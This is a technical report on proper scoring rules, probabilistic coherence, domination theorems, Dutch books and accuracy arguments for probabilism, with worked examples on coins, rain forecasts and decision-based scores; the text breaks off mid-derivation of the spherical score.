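# Proper scoring rules and incoherent probability reports from learned models

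## Probability reports, coherence and scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to rank their entrants. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, as Waghmare and Ziegel note in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The rules began in meteorology, and statisticians and machine learning engineers now also minimise them to fit models to data. Forecasters usually give more than one probability, though, and these may be inconsistent. Somebody who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain also at 60 per cent has made a mistake that can be detected before the outcome is known, because the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The question is how a scoring rule treats such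 mistakes.

### Outcomes, events and reports

A coin toss has two possible outcomes, heads and tails. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "heads" or "heads or tails", and it occurs when the actual outcome belongs to the set. A report is the number between 0 and 1 that a person or model gives for an event. A set of reports covers several events, for instance 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails.

For a second example, let E be the event that at least 10 millimetres of rain fall tomorrow, and F the event that any rain falls. E cannot occur without F, so the events are nested and tomorrow has three possible outcomes: heavy rain (both occur), light rain (only F occurs) and a dry day (neither occurs). A forecaster might report 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F.

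### Coherence

Under the axioms of probability, no probability is negative, an event that must occur has probability 1, and when two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A set of reports is coherent if a single probability distribution over the outcomes could have produced all of them, and otherwise it is incoherent. Reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails are incoherent because they sum to 1.2. Reports of 0.95 for heavy rain (E) and 0.55 for rain (F) are also incoherent, because heavy rain cannot be more likely than rain.

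Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who gave the word "coherent" this use, also described coherence geometrically. Each possible outcome corresponds to a list of truth values, with a 1 for every event that occurs and a 0 for every event that does not, and each list is a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. On a flat page, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A set of reports is coherent exactly when it lies in this convex hull. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) restates and proves this result.

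The reports for an event and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square. For a coin toss, the horizontal axis shows the report for heads and the vertical axis shows the report for tails. Only two corners represent possible outcomes, (1, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails. Their convex hull is the diagonal between them, where the two reports sum to 1. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies above the diagonal and (0.3, 0.3) lies below it.

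With the nested rain events, three corners are possible: (1, 1) for heavy rain, (0, 1) for light rain and (0, 0) for a dry day. The fourth corner, (1, 0), would mean heavy rain without rain, so the hull is a triangle. The reports (0.6, 0.9) lie inside it because they are the average of the three corners with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the probabilities of the three outcomes. The general result holds for the same reason. An event's probability is the total probability of the outcomes in which it occurs, which is the event's coordinate in the weighted average of the corners. Conversely, any point in the hull is a weighted average of the corners, and its weights can serve as a probability distribution over the outcomes.

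If two events have no logical connection, such as rain in Lima and a strike in Oslo, all four corners are possible, so the hull is the whole square and every pair of reports is coherent. Coherence therefore constrains only reports on logically related events.

### Three scoring rules

A score, or loss, is the penalty a report receives once the outcome is known. Throughout this report, lower scores are better, though some of the literature uses the opposite sign. The Brier score, from Brier's 1950 paper, is the squared distance between the report and the truth value. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. It is the basis of the cross-entropy loss in machine learning, according to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*. The spherical score, which comes from psychology, divides the probability given to the actual outcome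 by the Euclidean length of the full vector of probabilities. For a report x on a single event, the three scores are as follows.

| Score | Loss if the event occurs | Loss if it does not | Report of 0.6: occurs / does not | Report of 0.95: occurs / does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − x)² | x² | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.0025 / 0.9025 |
| Logarithmic | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) | 0.51 / 0.92 | 0.05 / 3.00 |
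| Spherical | −x / √(x² + (1 − x)²) | −(1 − x) / √(x² + (1 − x)²) | −0.83 / −0.55 | −0.999 / −0.05 |

The spherical values are negative, but this doesn't matter because adding the same constant to every value leaves comparisons unchanged. Only the logarithmic score has no upper bound. It assigns an infinite loss to a report of 0 for an event that then occurs.

### Propriety

Under the Brier score, a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting the probability she believes. Predd and colleagues work through the case of a forecaster who believes that an event has probability 0.6. If she reports 0.6, her expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. If she reports 0.65, it rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.65)² = 0.2425. In general, with belief p and report x, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second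 is zero only when x = p. The second term is the excess loss, the amount by which her expected loss exceeds that of an honest report. For the report of 0.65, it is 0.05², or 0.0025.

Absolute error, the distance |x − y| between the report x and the truth value y, fails the same test. A forecaster whose belief is 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she reports it honestly, but 0.47 if she exaggerates to 0.65. The expected loss is a straight line in x, so the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, as an exercise in the notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) asks the reader to show. A forecaster who minimises absolute error therefore reports only which side of one half her belief is on.

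The logarithmic and spherical scores are both proper. The expected logarithmic loss is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and setting its derivative to zero gives x = p. The expected spherical loss is minus the length of the projection of the belief (p, 1 − p) onto the direction of the report (x, 1 − x). The projection is longest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens when x = p.

A score is proper if, for every probability distribution, the expected loss under that distribution is at least as low for the distribution's own reports as for any others. It is strictly proper if the expected loss is strictly lower for the distribution's own reports. For a single event, every number between 0 and 1 is coherent, so "any others" has only one meaning. For several related events, it can mean either other coherent reports or all other reports, including incoherent ones. Waghmare and Ziegel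 use the first meaning, as do Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*; a score that meets their condition is strictly proper among probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the second, under which a score is strictly proper over all reports.

Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, defines propriety relative to an explicitly stated set of rivals. He calls a scoring rule "quasi-strictly proper" if every incoherent rival must do strictly worse in expectation but a coherent rival may tie. Much of the later argument depends on which of these conditions an author has assumed.

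### Additive scores, domination and Dutch books

The usual way to grade a set of reports with a single number is an additive score, which is a sum of one term for each event. Each term depends only on that event's report and on whether the event occurred. Predd and colleagues use the same formula for every event, while Pruss allows a different one for each, so that a forecast about an election may count for more than one about a football match. If every term is strictly proper for its own event, the sum is strictly proper over all reports, because each term's expected loss can be minimized separately. Some familiar scores, such as the spherical score, are not additive. For a race with three horses, the spherical score divides by the Euclidean length of the vector of three reports, so the report on each horse affects the others' contributions to the score.

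Once a set of reports has a total loss in every outcome, two sets can be compared without any probabilities at all. One set dominates another if its loss is strictly lower in every possible outcome. (Some authors call this strong domination, and speak of weak domination where ties are allowed.) Predd and colleagues' figures for the two nested events, with the Brier score summed over both, show it:

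| Outcome | Loss of 0.6 for E, 0.9 for F | Loss of 0.95 for E, 0.55 for F |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain: E and F occur | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Light rain: only F occurs | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Dry: neither occurs | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The coherent forecaster scores better whatever the outcome. For the coin, reporting 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails gives a total squared error of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whichever way it lands, while reporting 0.5 for each gives 0.50. Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of reports, some coherent set scores better in every outcome, under any score that sums the same continuous, strictly proper rule over the events.

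Absolute error again behaves differently. Under it, no pair of reports for an event and its negation dominates any other, so even the incoherent reports 0.6 and 0.6 are not dominated. This is because a pair's losses in the two possible outcomes add up to 2 whatever the reports, so a pair that does better than another in one outcome does worse by the same amount in the other.

An older argument against incoherent reports treats each report as the price at which its author will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those prices that loses money for the author in every outcome. An author who reports 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails pays 1.20 for a ticket on each, collects 1, and loses 0.20 however the coin lands. If the author reports 0.95 for heavy rain (E) and 0.55 for any rain (F), an opponent sells the author a ticket on E at 0.95 and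 buys one on F at 0.55, which immediately leaves the author down 0.40. The loss stays at 0.40 if the rain is heavy, because both tickets pay and the payments cancel, and if the day is dry, because neither ticket pays. If the rain is light, only the ticket on F pays, and the author loses a further 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that betting prices which break the axioms always allow a Dutch book. It also gives the converse, proved independently by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. De Finetti defined coherence as immunity to a Dutch book, and these two results show that his definition is equivalent to the one above. The entry notes that the loss is sure only if the bets are placed and settled. The author can decline to bet, and would be sure to gain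 if an opponent took the other side of every bet. Domination requires an agreed way of scoring, but no bets or opponent.

### Calibration and accuracy

People who work with forecasts ask more often whether they are calibrated than whether they are coherent. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability q occur with frequency q. For example, it should snow on 90 per cent of the days for which she announced a 90 per cent chance of snow. Checking calibration requires a long record of outcomes, while coherence can be checked from the reports and the logical relations between the events.

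Coherence and calibration do not imply each other. A forecaster who reports 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every morning, in a town where it rains on three days in ten, is coherent but badly calibrated. For an example of calibrated but incoherent reports, suppose that it rains on half of all days and that the barometer falls on half of them. Rain follows on 80 per cent of the days when it falls and on 20 per cent of the others. One part of a forecasting system uses the barometer and reports 0.8 or 0.2 for rain. Another part does not use it and reports 0.5 for no rain every day. Both series are calibrated, but the two reports sum to 1.3 on days when the barometer falls and to 0.7 on the others. Averaging over all days does not reveal the incoherence, because the average sum is exactly 1.

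A score measures accuracy, which is closeness to the truth values. An incoherent set of reports can be far more accurate than a coherent one. If an event has a true probability of 0.9, reports of 0.9 for it and 0.2 for its negation have an expected Brier loss of 0.19, while coherent but uninformative reports of 0.5 and 0.5 have an expected loss of 0.50. Domination means only that other reports would have a lower loss in every outcome. For example, 0.85 and 0.15 have a lower loss than 0.9 and 0.2 whether or not the event occurs.

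A set of reports that dominates another does not always fit the evidence better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads, and a person who reports 0.7 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Every set that dominates hers under the Brier score changes the report for heads, even though 0.7 matches the known chance.

In one decomposition, given by Waghmare and Ziegel, an expected proper score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the outcome. Discrimination is how much the forecasts, once recalibrated, improve on always quoting the overall frequency. The decomposition has no separate term for incoherence because every forecast in their framework is a probability distribution and therefore coherent.

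### The dispute

One side of the debate holds that any good scoring method penalizes all incoherence. In philosophy, the argument for this view goes back to a 1998 paper by James Joyce, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls the original dominance argument. According to this argument, on any acceptable measure of inaccuracy, an incoherent set of reports has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every outcome. The other side answers that this depends on how the reports are scored and what they are for. If reports matter only through the choices they lead to, two sets that lead to the same choices receive the same loss, and an incoherent set may have no rival that does better in every outcome. A further question is what either position implies for a trained model, since its training loss may never score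 two related reports together.

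## The case that proper scoring condemns every incoherent report

### From squared error to every proper score

De Finetti gave two tests of coherence in *Theory of Probability* (1974). One is the Dutch book, a betting test. In the other, he scored each report by its squared distance from the truth value and asked whether some other set of reports would have a lower total loss in every outcome. He proved that the two tests reject exactly the same sets of reports. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* why he wanted a second test. In the betting test, an opponent chooses which bets to trade and in what quantity, so a forecaster who tries to anticipate the opponent may announce prices that differ from her beliefs. Squared error involves no opponent, and it favours honest reports because it is proper.

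His proof treats the coherent reports as a convex hull. An incoherent set of reports is a point outside the hull, and the nearest point in the hull is closer to every corner than the incoherent point is. Since the Brier score is the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, the nearest point has a lower loss whatever happens. This reasoning relies on ordinary distance, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for other scoring rules.

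The statistician Leonard Savage described the general class of proper scores in 1971 and sketched how de Finetti's result might extend to them, though Schervish and colleagues note that he gave little detail. Dennis Lindley proved a broad extension in 1982. As Predd and colleagues describe his theorem, for each sufficiently regular score there is a transformation of the reports such that a set of reports has no dominating rival if and only if the transformed reports are coherent.

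Suppose a report x receives a penalty of (1 − x²)² if the event occurs and x⁴ if it does not, which is the Brier score applied to x² instead of x. A forecaster who thinks a coin is fair should report about 0.71 for both heads and tails, because the square of 0.71 is about one half. No other pair of reports dominates this one, although the two reports sum to about 1.41. Lindley's theorem shows that undominated reports can be converted into probabilities, which is weaker than showing that they are probabilities. Predd and colleagues removed the need for this conversion by requiring the score to be strictly proper. They circulated their proof in 2007 and published it in 2009, when Schervish and colleagues published a more general treatment.

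### The theorem

The theorem of Predd and colleagues concerns a finite list of events and an additive score whose terms are continuous and strictly proper, each for its own event. It has two parts:

- If a set of reports is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.
- If a set of reports is incoherent, some coherent set has a strictly lower loss in every outcome.

The result holds even with infinitely many outcomes, as long as the number of events is finite. If one set of reports scores at least as well as another in every outcome, then the second set is incoherent, and some coherent set scores better than it in every outcome.

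Strict propriety implies that no other set of reports does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. Suppose the coherent reports come from a probability distribution P. Under P, each term of the score has its lowest expected value only at P's own report, so any other set of reports has a higher expected loss. A set that did at least as well in every outcome could not have a higher expected loss, so no such set exists.

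### Why incoherent reports always have a better rival

The proof begins with a single event. Write s(1, x) for the loss of a report x if the event occurs and s(0, x) for its loss if it does not. A forecaster with belief p who reports x has an expected loss of p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x). For a fixed report x, this is a straight line when plotted against p. Drawing one line for every possible report gives a family of lines, and the forecaster's best achievable expected loss at each belief is the lower edge of the family. Such an edge always curves like a dome. Turned upside down, it becomes a convex function:

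φ(p) = −p·s(1, p) − (1 − p)·s(0, p)

The curve has no straight stretches because each belief has only one best report. The line for the report x touches the edge only at p = x, so it is the tangent there, and the two losses s(1, x) and s(0, x) are the heights of that line at p = 1 and p = 0. With y for the truth value, this gives a formula for the loss:

s(y, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

For the Brier score, φ(x) is x² − x, and substituting it gives (1 − x)² and x². For the logarithmic score, φ(x) is x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), the negative entropy of the report.

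The next step rewrites the loss as a kind of distance. The Bregman divergence d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x. It is never negative, and it is zero only when y = x. Comparing it with the formula for the loss gives s(y, x) = d(y, x) − φ(y), where the last term depends on the truth value but not on the report. Now add up the terms for all the events. Let v be the list of truth values in some outcome, f the set of reports, and D the sum of the single-event divergences:

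total loss of f in outcome v = D(v, f) + a constant that depends only on v

When two sets of reports are scored against the same outcome, the constant cancels, so the set with the smaller divergence has the lower loss. Under the Brier score, the constant is zero and the divergence D is the squared distance that de Finetti used.

Finally, let π be the coherent set of reports for which D(π, f) is smallest. This is the projection of f onto the convex hull, and it plays the part of de Finetti's nearest point. Predd and colleagues show that for every possible outcome v,

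D(v, π) ≤ D(v, f) − D(π, f)

The hull is convex, so a small step from π towards the corner v stays inside it. Since π has the smallest divergence from f of any point in the hull, the step cannot reduce that divergence, and its slope at π in the direction of v is therefore zero or positive. By the definitions, this slope equals D(v, f) − D(π, f) − D(v, π), and the inequality follows. Under squared distance, the condition on the slope means that the lines from π to f and from π to v meet at a right angle or wider. If the angle is exactly right, the two sides of the inequality are equal, which is Pythagoras' theorem.

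If f is incoherent, it differs from its projection π, so D(π, f) is positive. The projection therefore has a lower loss than f in every outcome, by at least D(π, f). Domination alone would guarantee only some reduction, however small. The inequality gives a lower bound on the extra loss from incoherence, which also makes it useful for analysing training losses that score related reports together.

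### Two projections worked out

For the coin with reports of 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails, the projection under the Brier score is 0.5 for each. The squared distance between the two pairs of reports is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the difference between their losses, 0.52 and 0.50, whichever way the coin lands.

In the rain forecast, the incoherent reports are 0.95 for heavy rain and 0.55 for any rain. They lie outside the triangle of coherent reports, whose nearest edge is the one where the two reports are equal. Projecting onto that edge replaces both reports with their average, 0.75, and the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Predd and colleagues used a different coherent pair, 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for any rain, which also dominates the incoherent reports.

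| Outcome | Loss of 0.95 and 0.55 | Loss of 0.75 and 0.75 | Saving from 0.75 and 0.75 | Saving from 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.735 |
| Dry | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 | 0.035 |

The projection lowers the loss by exactly 0.08 on a dry day and in heavy rain, because the corners for those outcomes are the two ends of the edge that contains it. The corner for light rain lies off that edge, so the reduction there is larger. The reports 0.6 and 0.9 lower the loss by less than half as much as the projection in two of the outcomes and by more in the third, so neither coherent report dominates the other, as the theorem requires.

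### Scores with no upper bound, and scores that jump

The logarithmic score can be infinite, and the slope of its φ is infinite at 0 and 1, but the proof still holds if every report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, the projection of 0.95 and 0.55 is about 0.83 for both events. Reporting the projection instead lowers the loss by 0.27 on a dry day or in heavy rain and by 1.64 in light rain.

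A report of exactly 0 or 1 needs separate treatment. If a forecaster reports 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, her logarithmic loss is 0.69 if the coin lands heads and infinite if it lands tails. The projection, 1 and 0, does better on heads but still has an infinite loss on tails, so it does not strictly dominate her report. Predd and colleagues solve this by mixing into the projection a little of the outcome it gives probability 0. Reports of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a loss of 0.21 on heads and 4.61 on tails, both lower than hers. In general, because the score is continuous, a small enough admixture makes the infinite losses finite while keeping most of the projection's advantage on the other outcomes.

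However, losses must not be infinitely negative. Schervish and colleagues construct a strictly proper rule that assigns a loss of minus infinity to a report of 0 for an event that fails to occur. No loss can be lower, so no rival dominates a forecaster who reports 1 for an event and 0 for a wider event that contains it. Predd and colleagues exclude such rules by defining losses as nonnegative.

Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores, and Schervish and colleagues found that it does not hold in full. Their counterexample is a strictly proper rule that adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score when a report is on the wrong side of 0.5. A report of exactly 0.5 incurs the penalty if the event occurs. Under this rule, reports of 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its negation have a total loss of 1.15 if the event occurs and 0.95 if it does not. No coherent pair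 dominates them, because the pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 1 either way, which exceeds 0.95, and every other coherent pair has a loss above 1.5 in one of the two outcomes. Some incoherent pairs do dominate them, such as 0.55 and 0.65. If reports may be randomized and scored by their average loss, every incoherent set is dominated by some randomized set, even under discontinuous scores, provided that each loss is bounded below and is continuous at its own minimum.

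Schervish and colleagues also examine scores that are proper but not strictly proper, so that for some belief, several reports are equally good. If such a score is continuous, any incoherent set of reports has a coherent alternative with either a lower loss in every outcome or the same loss in every outcome. In the extreme case, the score is always zero and all sets of reports tie. The claim that scoring penalizes all incoherence therefore depends on strictness, and anyone defending it has to explain why a good score must be strict.

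### Infinitely many events and conditional reports

When losses are summed over infinitely many events, an incoherent forecaster may have no rival whose total is strictly lower in every outcome, even if her mistake is obvious from a single event. Suppose she reports 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails on every toss in an endless series. Her Brier loss is 0.52 per toss, so her total is infinite. On each toss, any rival, coherent or not, has a loss of at least 0.5 for at least one of the two results. Some sequence of tosses therefore gives the rival an infinite total too, which is not strictly lower than hers.

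Schervish and colleagues avoid infinite totals by examining only finite parts of a collection of reports. The collection fails if some finite selection from it has a dominating rival. A Dutch book is likewise limited to finitely many bets. Under this definition, if the scores are continuous, strictly proper and bounded below, a collection of any size fails exactly when it is open to a Dutch book.

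This definition has a drawback that appears even with five events. Exactly one of three horses, A, B and C, will win. A forecaster reports 1 for A, 0.3 for B, 1 for C, 0.1 for "A or B" and 0.1 for "B or C". The reports for C and "A or B" are incoherent together, and any rival that dominates that pair must report less than 0.1 for "A or B". The reports for A and "B or C" are also incoherent together, and any rival that dominates that pair must report less than 0.1 for "B or C". At least one of the two compound events must occur, so no coherent set can give both of them less than 0.1. Each incoherent selection therefore has a rival that dominates it, but no single coherent rival dominates them all. This hardly matters for five events because, by the theorem, some coherent set dominates the whole list. For an infinite collection, the total score that would define such a rival may not exist.

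The definition also doesn't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many exclusive events. In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, a forecaster might report 0 for each ticket and 1 for the event that some ticket wins. Any finite selection of these reports is coherent, because all the probability could be on a ticket outside the selection. The whole collection is therefore coherent under the definition, although it violates the standard modern axioms, which do require infinite sums to add up. The equivalence holds for de Finetti's notion of coherence, which requires only finite sums to add up.

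The test also misses some incoherent conditional reports. Schervish and colleagues score a conditional report only if its condition occurs. Suppose a forecaster says that a candidate, if she runs, has a 0.9 chance of winning the election and a 0.7 chance of losing it. These reports sum to 1.6, yet they pass the test because every forecaster's loss is zero if the candidate does not run, so no rival is strictly better in every outcome. Schervish and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition that prevents domination when the condition occurs could rule out such reports, but they leave this as a conjecture.

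### From the theorem to rational belief

Philosophers have used this mathematical theorem to argue for probabilism, the thesis that a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the probability axioms. Joyce's 1998 argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) reconstructs it, treats credences as options and judges them by their inaccuracy. It assumes that only accuracy makes credences good or bad as credences, that any measure of inaccuracy meets certain mathematical conditions, and that it is irrational to take one option when another is better in every outcome. By the theorem, an incoherent person could work out in advance that some other credences are closer to the truth, so her own are irrational.

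The argument assumes that accuracy is the only source of value for credences. If credences had another virtue, such as fitting the evidence, every dominating rival might lack it, as in the case of the trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads. Defenders answer with arguments that derive the rules of evidence from accuracy too, including the rules for matching credences to known chances and for updating on new evidence. Christopher Meacham replied in 2018 that these arguments use different principles of choice, which may be incompatible.

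In 2002 Patrick Maher objected to one of Joyce's mathematical conditions, which requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is strictly less inaccurate. Joyce had defended it by arguing that if a change does not improve accuracy, a further change of the same size in the same direction should not improve it either. Maher pointed out that this argument supports only a weaker condition, under which the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. Absolute error meets the weaker condition, but it can reverse Joyce's conclusion. If exactly one of three horses will win, credences of 1/3 each have a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever horse wins, while credences of 0 each have a total of 1, so the incoherent set dominates the coherent one.

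Philosophers now usually assume that the measure is additive, continuous and strictly proper, and rely on the theorem of Predd and colleagues. Joyce defended strict propriety in 2009 with an argument discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. For any probability distribution, a person could learn that it gives the true chances, and her only rational response would be to adopt it. If the measure were not strictly proper, some rival to one of these distributions would have at least as much expected accuracy, calculated using that distribution. A person who held the distribution could then switch to the rival without fault, so holding it would not be her only rational response. Alan Hájek objected that some distributions may not be possible chances, for instance those that cover claims about the chances themselves.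 The same objection might extend to distributions over claims in mathematics or ethics. Another worry is that the same reasoning would protect an incoherent set of credences if a person became certain that it was her only rational response. Replying that only coherent sets could have that status would assume what the argument is meant to prove.

Williams and Pettigrew defend the same scores differently. They consider a person who must give the same credence to every proposition on a list. They hold that if two of three propositions are true, her best common credence is 2/3. Absolute error fails this test because it makes 1 the best common credence. They prove that the additive, continuous measures that pass the test on every list are exactly the strictly proper ones. This defence is better than Joyce's because it does not assume that coherent credences should be safe from dominance. Its weakness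 is the test, which is natural for repeated coin tosses but less so for unrelated claims about geography, tennis and literature.

The principle about choice also needs refinement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which a player may accept 2 units of value for certain or name a whole number k. If she names k, God gives her either 2^(k−1) units or 2 − 1/2^(k−1) units. Naming k + 1 gives more than naming k in both cases, so every number is dominated. Nothing dominates the certain 2 units, because every number gives less than 2 in the worse case. Yet by naming 11 the player risks only about a thousandth of a unit for the chance of 1,024, and it would be odd to call that irrational. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, therefore counts an option as irrational only if it is dominated by an option that is not itself dominated, even by one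 that merely ties with it in some outcomes and beats it in others.

The theorem satisfies this stricter principle because it guarantees that the coherent rival is itself undominated. In Pettigrew's example, Cleo has a credence of 0.7 in a claim X and 0.6 in its negation. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower her Brier loss from 0.45 to 0.405 if X is true and from 0.65 to 0.605 if X is false. No other pair of credences dominates these.

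### Different scores favour different rivals

Many scores are continuous and strictly proper, and a rival that dominates an incoherent report under one of them may or may not dominate it under another. In the rain example, 0.75 for both events dominates 0.95 and 0.55 under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic projection, about 0.83 for both events, does not dominate the original report under the Brier score, because its Brier loss on a dry day is 1.37, compared with 1.205 for the original report.

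In other cases, no single set of credences dominates the incoherent one under every proper score. Under the ordinary Brier score, the coherent sets that dominate Cleo's credences give X a probability between 0.526 and 0.570. Suppose instead that errors about X count nine times as much as errors about its negation. This weighted score is still additive and strictly proper, but the dominating coherent sets now give X a probability between 0.658 and 0.676. The two ranges do not overlap, so no coherent set dominates hers on both scores, and no incoherent set does either. If Cleo moves to 0.55 for X and 0.45 for its negation, and the weighted score is the right one, her loss when X is true rises from 1.17 to 2.03.

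Aaron Bronfman objected to Joyce, in an unpublished manuscript, that if several measures of inaccuracy are legitimate, any specific advice to an incoherent person may be bad advice on one of them, so perhaps she may reasonably keep her credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that a rule of rationality need not say how to fix the credences it faults. On every legitimate measure, Cleo's credences have a better alternative and coherent credences have none, and this difference is enough to fault hers. The second is that each person has a single measure of her own, which determines which advice is right for her. That is a strong assumption about people who may never have thought about measures of inaccuracy.

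The first reply is better, but it shows only that Cleo's credences have a fault. It leaves open whether switching to any particular reports would be an improvement. The objection has less force outside philosophy. A forecasting tournament announces its score in advance, and an engineer chooses a loss before fitting a model. Once the score is fixed, an incoherent set of reports has a definite projection, and switching to that projection improves the score by at least a definite amount.

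A fixed score may weight events differently, but the weights must not depend on the outcome. Ben Levinstein argued in 2018 that importance often does depend on the outcome. For example, a person's credences about a stranger's well-being matter a great deal if the two meet and fall in love, but very little if they never meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that with such weights the measure is no longer strictly proper and the domination argument fails.

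### Credences that come with beliefs

Pettigrew himself identified a gap in the argument. Many philosophers hold that people have outright beliefs as well as credences, and that a person believes a claim when her credence in it passes some threshold. If beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate separately from credences, a change of credence that crosses the threshold changes the belief and its contribution to the total loss.

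Suppose Cleo's threshold for belief is 0.65, and the loss is 0 for a true belief, 1 for a false belief and 0.35 for suspended judgment. These values make believing better than suspending judgment exactly when the probability exceeds the threshold. With credences of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in its negation, Cleo believes X and suspends judgment on the negation. If X is true, her total loss is 0.45 from her credences plus 0.35 from suspending judgment, or 0.80. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, she would suspend judgment on both claims, and her total loss would be 0.405 + 0.70 = 1.105. The coherent pair that dominated her credences therefore does not dominate her credences and beliefs taken together, and neither does any other coherent pair.

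Pettigrew concludes that defenders of the accuracy argument who accept the threshold view should treat believing a claim as just having a high credence in it. Beliefs then add no separate term to the loss, and the theorem applies as before. This reply works because a belief is plausibly the same thing as a high credence. It would not extend to a loss that arises from actions, since betting on rain or carrying an umbrella is more than having a credence about the weather.

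## The case that a score based on decisions need not condemn incoherence

### Grading reports by the choices they lead to

People use probability reports to make choices, so one way to grade the reports is by how well those choices turn out. Pruss (2021) constructed a score of this kind in a January blog post, *Nonadditive strictly proper scoring rules and arguments for probabilism*. An agent faces a fixed menu of options, each with a payoff in every possible outcome. For each option, she multiplies the payoff in each outcome by her report for that outcome and adds up the products. She takes the option with the highest total, and her loss is the negative of the payoff she then receives.

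Suppose a market trader must decide whether to open her stall. She reports probabilities of 0.3 for heavy rain, 0.3 for light rain and 0.6 for a dry day. These reports are incoherent because they sum to 1.2.

| Option | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry | Total with 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | Total with 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | −4 | 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Stay shut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

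She opens, so her loss is 4 in heavy rain, −2 in light rain and −5 on a dry day.

This score is proper. If an agent's reports come from a probability distribution, the total for each option is its expected payoff under that distribution, so she takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Any other reports, coherent or not, lead her to an option on the same menu, so they can't give her a higher expected payoff.

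In the last column of the table, the trader divides her reports by their sum. The new reports are coherent, and every total shrinks by the same factor, so she still opens. Pruss observes that any incoherent set of reports can be rescaled into a coherent one this way, as long as at least one single outcome has a positive report. With the same rule for breaking ties, the original and rescaled sets lead to the same choice from every menu and have the same loss in every outcome. Any set of reports that dominated the original would therefore dominate the rescaled set too. That is impossible under a proper score, because the dominating set would then have a lower expected loss than the rescaled set under the rescaled set's own distribution.

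The trader never uses her reports for events that combine several outcomes. She could report 0.3 for heavy rain, 0.3 for light rain and only 0.05 for rain of any kind without changing her loss.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses rules that pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility but not about other features of its outcome, because a rule that rewarded both would let the expert gain by recommending actions with predictable results.

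### A menu that gives the spherical score

With only two options on the menu, many coherent sets of reports tie as well. For example, a trader who reports 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 also opens her stall. To distinguish between coherent reports, Pruss uses an infinite menu containing every option whose squared payoffs sum to at most 1. For a coin toss, each option is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs on heads and on tails, and the options fill a disc of radius 1. With three outcomes they fill a ball, and the same definition works in higher dimensions.

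Write r₁, …, rₙ for the reports on the single outcomes and g₁, …, gₙ for the payoffs of an option. The agent maximizes r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ. This sum equals the length of the vector r times the length of the vector g times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when g points in the same direction as r and has the greatest length allowed, which is 1. The best option is therefore r divided by its own length, and the loss when outcome j occurs is

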